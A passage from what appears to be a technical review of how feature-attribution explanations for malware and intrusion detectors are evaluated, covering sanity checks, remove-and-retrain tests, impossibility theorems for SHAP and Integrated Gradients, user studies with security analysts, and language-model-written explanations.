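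The problem would be worse for Android malware. An app has only a tiny fraction of Drebin's 545,000 features, so with an all-zero baseline, almost every attribution is zero for any network. Two unrelated networks could therefore appear to have nearly identical explanations. A fair comparison has to keep the signs of the attributions and leave out the features the app lacks.

### The dispute over the test

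Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the test against Guided Backpropagation. If a picture contains a single object, a random network may respond mainly to that object, as a trained network should, so similar maps for the two networks would be correct. They built tasks in which the correct explanation was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the correct object for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. They still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed.

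Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections, one of which is that the test favors noisy explanations. An explainer that returned new random numbers each time would get almost the best possible score, because its maps before and after scrambling would be unrelated. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, which may have helped them pass.

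The other objection is to the order in which the test scrambles a network's layers. If the first layer ignores a file's timestamp, the whole network ignores it however random the later layers are, so a faithful explanation gives the timestamp zero both before and after scrambling. This similarity counts against the explanation in the test. Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the image regions that each ranked highest. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods, the reverse of the ranking from the scrambling test. Binder helped to develop LRP, but the argument about ignored features does not depend on which method does best.

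Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The first averages explanations over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The second scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much the complexity of the explanation rises:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

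Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the explanations before and after scrambling, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, which is low if most of them have similar values. Of the ten methods tested, none was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. The second repair also has a weakness, because a histogram does not record which feature received which value. If all the credit moved to different features, the score could still be zero, as if nothing had changed.

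These experiments cover only neural networks, mostly on images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, do respond to scrambling. A random forest has no layers to scramble, but one can train it on shuffled labels and compare its explanations with those of a forest trained on the true labels. Passing either test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. Failing is more informative, provided the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions and the two models should have different explanations.

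### Removing features, with and without retraining

In Warnecke and colleagues' removal test, the score may fall because the deleted features mattered, or only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their image network classified 76.7% of intact pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on such pictures reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task.

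Their own test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), therefore retrains the model:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every training and test example.
2. In each example, replace the top-ranked features, say the top 30%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat with different random starting weights and different shares of removed features.

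The faster accuracy falls as the top-ranked features are removed, the better the ranking. On three photo datasets, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of several noisy copies of an image, clearly beat it.

Hooker and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test on artificial data with 16 features:

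$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is zero for all but the first four features, so the other twelve contain no information about the label. The researchers ranked these twelve first, which is the worst possible order. As they removed them, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve were gone. They concluded that a completely wrong ranking had scored well on the test without retraining.

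The formula suggests a different reading, in which the twelve useless features are suppressors, like the advertising library's calls in the earlier Android example. Every feature contains the same large disturbance $\eta$, and a linear model can use these twelve to subtract it from the other four. If the original model did this, it did depend on them, as the test without retraining indicated, and ROAR's result was still correct as a description of the data.

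ROAR can give misleading scores when features are redundant. Suppose a detector uses feature A but not its exact copy, B. A perfect explanation ranks A first, but when A is removed, the retrained detector uses B instead and loses no accuracy, so the explanation scores no better than a useless one. Tolay found this kind of redundancy in network traffic, where retraining without the feature that XGBoost ranked highest made almost no difference.

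The removal itself can also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage. As an illustration, suppose that all malicious apps and no benign ones request permission to send text messages, and that every app has a LAUNCHER entry. An explainer ranks the permission first for malicious apps and the LAUNCHER entry first for benign ones. ROAR sets the top feature to zero:

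| App | Permission, before | LAUNCHER, before | Permission, after | LAUNCHER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the only informative feature is removed, the retrained model can still classify every app correctly by the LAUNCHER entry, which was uninformative before the removal. ROAR would then give the explanation the worst possible score. The 2022 paper proposes a variant, ROAD, which replaces each removed pixel with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to hide which ones were removed. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this works only for images, because a permission or a port number has no neighbours to blend.

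A good ROAR score can also mislead. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. This is probably because the test then removes connected patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed half the pixels at random, but 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area.

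This bias probably matters less for permissions or flow records, whose order is arbitrary, than for raw bytes. Song and colleagues also prove a more general point using two features that are both coin flips, with the label equal to the first. A fixed list that ranks the first feature on top gets a perfect ROAR score, although it was written without looking at any model. ROAR gives high scores to lists of features that are informative in the data, whether or not the model uses them.

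Both kinds of removal test apply to any model, but ROAR needs an extra step for models that select features, as tree ensembles often do. Hooker and colleagues advise blanking out the features the original model does not use before retraining, because the new trees could otherwise start using them.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran a related experiment on network traffic, keeping only the top-ranked features and retraining four kinds of classifier on them. Using SHAP's ranking for their deep network, they removed 85% of the features, and F1 fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Using Integrated Gradients, they removed 90.5%, and F1 fell by 0.9 points. These losses were low partly because they stopped removing features once a small random forest's F1 fell by more than one point. The rankings were useful for building smaller detectors, but this does not show that the rankings explained the original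 network's decisions.

### A theorem on SHAP and Integrated Gradients

An analyst who sees a high attribution for a flow's duration may conclude that a shorter flow would have scored lower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

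- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. These conditions are slightly stricter than its inventors stated, because the score's gradient must exist at almost every point on the path from the baseline to the input. This fails for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), because the path from zero runs entirely along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the gradient is undefined.

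The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and part of the baseline lies just outside that range. Second, the model could have any of the behaviours in question near the input and be piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases near the input, and decides from the attributions alone. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and sensitivity the same for the least favourable falling model. Then

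$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as the score changing with this feature or staying constant.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. One model's score rises in the neighbourhood of the input and the other's falls. Outside the neighbourhood, the proof adjusts the slope of each model's line until the average score over the baseline reaches a chosen value. By completeness, this average determines the attribution, so both models can have the same attribution. By linearity, the construction works one feature at a time. If the analyst answers "falling" with probability $h$ on seeing these attributions, sensitivity is at most $h$ and specificity is at most $1 - h$.

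With one feature, every complete method gives the same answer: the score minus the average score. Suppose the feature is a flow's duration, the baseline durations are spread evenly from 0 to 10 seconds, and the flow lasts 5 seconds. Here are four detectors:

| Detector | Score at 4, 5 and 6 seconds | Score elsewhere | Average score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Straight line from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
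| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | Straight line from 1 to 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Falls to 0 at 3 and 7 seconds, then stays there | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | Falls to 0 at 3 and 7 seconds, then stays there | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A and C behave identically between 4 and 6 seconds, but their attributions differ. A and B have the same attribution, although they react to a longer flow in opposite ways. A detector that gave every flow 0.5 would also get an attribution of 0, so an attribution of 0 does not mean that the detector ignores duration. All these attributions are correct, but they compare the flow with the baseline, while the analyst asked about slightly longer flows.

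### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem as stated does not cover trees, because a tree's score changes in steps and cannot follow a sloping line. But the same construction works with steps. Suppose one tree gives a score of 0 below 4.5 seconds, 0.5 from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds, and 1 above that, and a second tree has the 0 and the 1 swapped. The 5-second flow gets an attribution of 0 with either tree, even though lengthening it to 6 seconds raises the first tree's score to 1 and lowers the second's to 0.

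Yes/no features fall outside the theorem because they have no range of nearby values. If a model has one such feature, present in a share $p$ of the baseline, then for an app that has the feature, its SHAP value is $(1-p)(f(1)-f(0))$, and the sign correctly shows whether removing the feature would lower the score. With several features, interactions can make the sign unreliable, as the logical counterexamples to SHAP showed.

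The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the score responded. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score and whether the score was sensitive to that feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. For Integrated Gradients,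 a baseline of average values was generally worse than one of minimum values, which a user could not have learned in advance from the method itself.

None of the datasets came from security, and the networks for tabular data were small. The results don't contradict El-Mahmoud and colleagues, who found SHAP fairly faithful for intrusion detectors when they replaced features with their averages. That replacement is close to SHAP's own comparison with a baseline, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues studied small changes to features.

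Local methods have limits too. Gradients reveal little about the effects of larger changes and are useless for tree models. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven on inputs near a decision boundary, where the best way to change the classification can switch abruptly. An explanation that varies smoothly with the input must therefore sometimes indicate the wrong change.

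### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits only what an analyst can infer from attributions, so the analyst can still test the model directly. For example, to learn whether a detector would still flag a flow that lasted two seconds longer, the analyst can change the duration and run the detector again.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many such queries are enough to find out whether a score depends on a feature. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of width $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it finds the effect with a probability of at least

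$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten features.

The formula applies only if there is a limit on how steeply the score can change, so it doesn't cover tree ensembles, but these are easier to test. If all other features stay fixed, an ensemble's score can change only at the thresholds its trees use for the feature being tested. If there are 30 different thresholds, they divide the feature's range into 31 intervals, and one query in each gives the score for every possible value. For a yes/no feature, two queries are enough with any model.

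Direct tests can still mislead if the altered record is impossible, for example if a flow's duration changes but its packet rate does not.

### When explanations disagree

On both Android malware and network traffic, explainers often gave different explanations of the same model, but this alone doesn't show that any of them was wrong. General tests don't resolve these differences, because their results also conflict. Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, passed Yona and Greenfeld's, beat the gradient methods when Binder and colleagues blurred image regions, and did no better than chance in ROAR. Choosing an explainer because it won a benchmark therefore also means choosing the property that benchmark measures.

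Averaging the conflicting lists does not help with questions about nearby behaviour. If two methods are complete and linear for the same baseline, their average is too, so the theorem also applies to it. Agreement between methods does not make an attribution reliable for these questions either, because in Bilodeau and colleagues' construction, all complete and linear methods give the same attribution, yet it does not show how the model behaves nearby.

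Disagreement is easier to resolve when part of the answer is known. In one experiment, El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered some features of a flow and checked whether the explanation pointed to them. LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6% of cases, and their rule-respecting version did so in 15%. The altered features' average rank improved from 73 to 41. By this measure, the new version was better but still poor. The test is imperfect because a network may correctly rely on unaltered features.

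Gan and colleagues add that attackers can deliberately manipulate an explanation without changing the model's prediction.

### When to rely on an attribution

Before using an explanation that ranks duration first for a flagged flow, an analyst has to decide what they want to learn from the ranking. SHAP or Integrated Gradients can explain why the flow scored higher than a baseline of ordinary traffic. These methods offer no guarantee about whether a shorter flow would have passed, which depends on the classifier's behaviour near that flow. Establishing whether the duration was enough to determine the classifier's decision requires a logical proof.

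If an attribution method uses a baseline, the analyst needs a reason for choosing it. For a flagged UDP flow, recent benign UDP flows from the same network are easier to justify than an all-zero record. If duration drops out of the top five features when the analyst switches to another equally reasonable set of flows, the ranking depends on the choice of baseline.

Explainers that use random samples need several runs. The statistical test that Gan and colleagues designed for noisy copies of an input also works for repeated runs. If a feature's median attribution were no higher than a given threshold, each run would exceed that threshold at most half the time, and the chance that at least nine of ten independent runs would exceed it would be at most 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. An analyst who sees nine or more of ten runs exceed the threshold can therefore be fairly confident that the feature's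 high value is not an accident of sampling. Repeated runs do not test faithfulness, and they are pointless for a deterministic method such as TreeSHAP.

Any claim about what the detector would do needs a direct test. If an analyst reports that the system flagged a flow because of its duration, they should shorten the flow, adjust the fields that depend on duration, and check whether the alert disappears.

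## What security analysts do with explanations

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and network for attacks. Its analysts triage alerts from detectors, which means quickly deciding which ones deserve a closer look. The team then investigates those alerts and responds to the ones that prove to be attacks. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) cites guidance that separates detecting an anomaly from confirming or refuting it.

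| Stage | Question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Does this alert deserve a closer look? | The file or traffic itself, the detector's confidence, similar past alerts |
| Investigation | What happened, and what else is affected? | Related events on a timeline, the attacker's likely aims |
| Response | What should we block or shut down? | The addresses, ports and machines involved, the organisation's approved procedure |

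The last column is based mainly on interviews with 18 security practitioners in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023). A feature attribution explains one detector's score for one file or flow, so it can help with triage. It contains nothing about other machines and rarely includes anything an analyst could block, though Drebin's explanation of GoldDream did include the address of the attackers' server.

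### What practitioners said they wanted

Seven of the 18 were managers, and only two had the job title of security analyst. The others were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

The practitioners complained more about false alarms than about missing explanations, which researchers often name as the main obstacle to machine learning in SOCs. One manager said that customers annoyed by a tool's false alarm rate will "immediately throw it out". Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, because another tool might catch them. The ranking of false alarms above explanations depends more on how strongly participants spoke than on counts, since ten named correct detection as a factor in choosing a tool and ten named usability, which includes understanding a tool's output. The two complaints also overlap, because a good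 explanation could make a false alarm quicker to dismiss.

Most detection in these workplaces still relied partly on human-written rules, which participants did not always find easier to interpret than learned models. One manager described analysts who respond to an alert by looking for whoever wrote the rule. A researcher checked both rules and learned models for false alarms by running them on historical data. Only two participants mentioned usability problems with rule-based tools, while seven called such tools usable. The interviews therefore show that readable rules can be hard to understand, but not how often. The problem is likely to grow with the number of rules, which reached the thousands for IDSForge.

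Mink and colleagues also showed participants four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples and the object's history. Fifteen of the 18 expected highlighted features to help, although only three had ever seen them in a security tool. Seven would use them to check the model, for example by comparing its reasons with their own. Participants wanted more context to understand the attack itself. One manager compared a machine learning alert to a car's check engine light, which signals a fault without identifying it. They wanted to know who was attacking, whether the attack fitted a pattern and which addresses and ports to block.

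Suggested actions also carry risks. Another manager pointed out that they might conflict with the SOC's playbooks, which set out approved steps for each kind of incident. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

### A tool that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports what 11 analysts did when they received an explanation tool at work. They belonged to a large company's incident response team and took turns handling alerts. A classifier already labelled PDFs and files with macros as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used TreeSHAP to identify the ten features that most influenced each label and showed them as red and green bars.

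To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers added code to the file-scanning program to record clicks and mouse movements. They combined these logs with the audit records of the incident tracking system, where analysts register their decisions. The logs covered 36 days before the tool's introduction and 43 days after it. In that time the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper analysis.

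Analysts opened an older explanation display for two of nine events before the new one was introduced, and opened the new one for two of eight events afterwards. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that the deployment had failed for incident handling. One reason was that analysts worked mainly in the incident tracking system, which showed the classifier's label, while the explanation was in a collapsible menu in the scanning program. Some analysts also said they did not use the tool because they had missed the researchers' one-day training session.

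The other reason, which a better menu would not change, was that checking why a classifier chose its label was not part of these analysts' job. Several detectors often gave conflicting results for the same file, and looking at the file was usually quicker than studying how one detector had reached its result. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists poor integration with existing tools among the most persistent barriers to explanations in SOCs.

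The evidence shows that providing explanations and training does not guarantee that analysts will use the explanations, but it shows little else. The analysis covers only the 17 promoted events, although explanations might have been most useful for dismissing some of the other 2,817 alerts. The paper reports that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the logs recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. They agreed in 15 of the 16 events with a definite label.

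Three people who maintained the classifier were more interested. Their work includes finding wrong predictions, determining the correct label and adding these cases to the training data. They wanted the tool to show the classifier's confidence and the total weight on each side, because a chart of ten features out of hundreds does not show how close the decision was. Daoudi and colleagues made the same objection to Drebin's top-five lists. The maintainers also wanted definitions of obscure features such as "pdf text keyword view", and a link from each feature to the part of the file that produced its value.

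One maintainer trusted the analysts' judgement more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If maintainers use analysts' decisions as training labels, those labels could therefore repeat the model's own mistakes.

### Reported trust and warranted reliance

A person relies on a detector appropriately if they accept its correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. A trust questionnaire cannot measure this, because someone who accepts every verdict may report high trust. It also does not measure trust as Jacobs and colleagues define it, which is the expectation that a model will work on traffic beyond its test data.

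In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) asked 15 cybersecurity specialists in Bangladesh to evaluate a system that used SHAP to explain two deep intrusion detectors. The participants worked through a case and rated the system's trustworthiness, reliability and usability on five-point scales. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone accepted a wrong verdict. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for trust, which shows that participants answered the trust questions consistently, not that they were right to trust the system. They also describe software errors that gave some SHAP values the wrong dimensions. Participants could have rated the explanations highly whether or not the attributions were correct. The researchers plan to measure reliance in future work.

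Analysts can also be right to distrust a tool. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, 2020), six US Navy analysts used two tools to follow simulated attacks. One tool, a malware detector, always reported 100% confidence, which led an analyst to ask why anyone should trust its score. The analyst's suspicion was reasonable because a confidence score that never changes contains no information.

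The other tool, Situ, scores how unusual network traffic is, and it was harder to use without knowing how the scores were calculated. Some analysts confused unusual traffic with malicious traffic. The researchers had explained the scores beforehand, but only one analyst later claimed to understand them. That analyst had the lowest share of false conclusions with Situ, three out of seven, compared with four out of five for the least successful user. But with the malware detector, the same analyst had the highest share of false conclusions among the six analysts. These are too few cases to show that understanding a score leads to better decisions.

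### Do explanations help people catch wrong verdicts?

Testing this requires an experiment in which some of the model's verdicts are wrong. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) recruited 200 people online and asked each to judge whether 80 emails were spam. Participants saw the verdict of a random forest that used 13 yes/no features, such as whether the email contained a link. Depending on the email, they also saw SHAP values for three, seven or none of the features. The model was right 50% of the time in half the conditions and 88% of the time in the other half.

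Explanations did not make participants more accurate. When the model missed a spam email, participants who saw more features were more likely to accept the mistake, especially with the more accurate model. This is a concern for malware detection, where a missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm. The finding is limited because each person in the 88% condition saw only five missed spam emails, one for each way of displaying the explanation. The researchers also created the wrong verdicts by reversing correct ones without changing the features or their values, so participants never saw a real explanation of an error.

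Reported trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. In the same experiment, Stites and colleagues found that participants who said they trusted the model less took longer to decide but agreed with it about as often as the others did.

In a newer experiment, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked three equal groups, 57 people in all with experience of AI, to judge the same 20 intrusion alerts from drone networks. An XGBoost detector was right on 14 of the alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only the detector's verdict. The second had a dashboard with SHAP values, plots of each feature's general effect, examples of changes that would alter the verdict, and a tool for trying out other values. The third could ask a language model, Llama 3.1, about the same material. Participants answered both before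 and after using their interface.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong first answer when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but a person who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. The dashboard group did only slightly better than that, and the chat group did about the same.

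If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages also suggest that explanations improved results by persuading people to accept correct verdicts, but did not help them reject wrong ones. Participants without explanations would have accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. The dashboard group would have accepted 13 correct and 4.2 wrong, and the chat group 13 correct and 4.8 wrong.

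The last row of the table suggests that explanations even led people to abandon correct answers. That row is based on few decisions per person, because it counts only cases where the participant was right at first and the detector was wrong, which happened on only six alerts. Individual results varied widely, and Nguyen and colleagues report an overall difference between the three groups but no separate test of dashboard against chat. The participants were not security analysts, who might know better when to doubt a verdict. Ratings of trust were nearly identical for the dashboard and the chat, at 4.20 and 4.23, so they again did not reflect the difference in behaviour.

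Faithful explanations may not solve this problem. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict can be convincing. As with Drebin's false alarms, the reader needs outside knowledge to reject it, such as knowing that a backup was running at the time. Li and Gadyatskaya mention a similar result from a study of diabetes management by van der Waa and colleagues, in which explanations using rules and explanations using examples both persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance.

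Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did include practising analysts, 12 of them, along with 12 students. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 |
| Changes that would alter the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 |
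| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 |

The style of explanation clearly mattered in this study, but every condition included an explanation, so the results can't show whether any style was better than none. The recommendations came from a fixed template, not a trained detector, and the paper does not report how often they were wrong. The "trust calibration" questionnaire measured how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted it at the right times. Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, observed that people read the written reasons quickly and that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

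### Explanations written by language models

Many analysts find a list of feature names and numbers hard to read, so researchers have begun to use language models to turn it into sentences. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes PAIEL, a system that gives the language model extra information about network protocols. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and useful than those of a baseline model. Their ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed, not how faithfully they describe the way the classifier reached its decision.

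Some systems do not use attributions. In *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025), the language model receives a flow record and the information that a detector flagged it. It can describe why such a flow might be malicious, but it has no data on how the detector reached its decision.

For one flow, GPT-4 gave eight reasons. The first was a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds (about 72 minutes), which it labeled a possible sign of data theft. But the same record lists a duration of 47 in each direction, and 4,294,920 is almost exactly $2^{32}/1000 - 47$, so the long duration is very probably a counter error in a connection that lasted 47 milliseconds. GPT-4 also flagged the SYN and FIN flags as suspicious because they occurred together, as if in one packet. A flow record combines the flags of all its packets, so any TCP connection that opens and closes normally has both. An analyst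 with an attribution could at least have learned whether the detector used the duration or the flags.

Houssel and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 and found that some of their explanations contained invented values and some treated ordinary port numbers as unusual. Adding definitions of the features, protocol names and information about the addresses improved the results by more than 20%. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a perfect description of the traffic doesn't explain how the detector reached its decision.

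A written explanation can help people understand even a readable model. Houssel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ziem and colleagues gave people either rules from a decision-tree detector or a language model's explanation of those rules. People given the explanation scored 39.5% higher on a quiz about the detector's decisions. Ziem and colleagues did not rigorously check whether the explanations were correct.

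*ExAI5G* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2026) uses Integrated Gradients to explain a transformer that detects attacks on 5G networks, and extracts a small decision tree that imitates the transformer. It then gives a language model the detector's prediction, the rule that applies, and the five most influential features with their values and attributions.

The instructions to the language model confuse the sign of a feature's attribution with the size of the feature's value. The model must describe the value as "high", "large", "elevated" or "a key indicator" if the attribution is positive, and use words such as "low" or "absent" if it is negative. But the sign only shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score. If a gap of 0.001 seconds between packets raised the score because it was so short, the text may wrongly describe the gap as "high".

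The automatic test of faithfulness has the same flaw, because it checks whether the wording matches the sign of the attribution. The false sentence about a high gap could pass, and a true one about a low gap could fail. The paper reports that language models can score perfectly on faithfulness, but such scores mainly show that the models followed their instructions.

The text also passes on artefacts in a more persuasive form. It calls frame.time_relative, the time since the traffic recording began, a key indicator. Like the sequence number in the 5G-NIDD data, this feature may reveal when the researchers staged an attack but nothing about what the attack does. An analyst who saw only the feature name might wonder why it mattered, but the phrase "key indicator" suggests that it is a real sign of an attack. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* notes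 that a feature can be associated with incidents without the model depending on it, and that the model can depend on a feature without that dependence being specific to the behaviour in question.

Another language model rated how useful each explanation would be to an analyst. It received only the text, and its instructions reserved the top score for explanations that also suggested a type of attack or a next step. A confident but wrong explanation could therefore score well. Two human experts rated 20 of the explanations in a pilot study, but Sheikhi and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped either expert make better decisions.

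A written explanation can preserve an error in the attribution, hide the clues to it and add new errors. We don't know how often readers miss these errors. In the drone experiment, the chat group abandoned correct answers more often than the dashboard group, although both had the same underlying material. However, the experiment did not check whether the chat's summaries were accurate. A more direct test would plant a known error in an attribution and compare how often people spot it in a list and in prose.

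### Feature-based and deep detectors in analysts' hands

No study discussed here compares how well analysts perform with feature-based and deep detectors. The experiments that measured analysts' decisions used XGBoost, a random forest and a fixed template. Ayan and colleagues had specialists rate explanations of two deep networks but did not measure the specialists' decisions. The Navy analysts used two very different tools, but Oesch and colleagues' study was exploratory and not designed to compare them.

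There is therefore no direct evidence that analysts catch more of a random forest's mistakes than a neural network's, or that exact attributions help them more than approximate ones. A fair experiment would give both detectors the same features and present their explanations in the same format, so that differences in input or display could not explain the result. It would also need to include real errors from each detector. Fan and colleagues' random forest and small neural network for Android malware would be a suitable pair.
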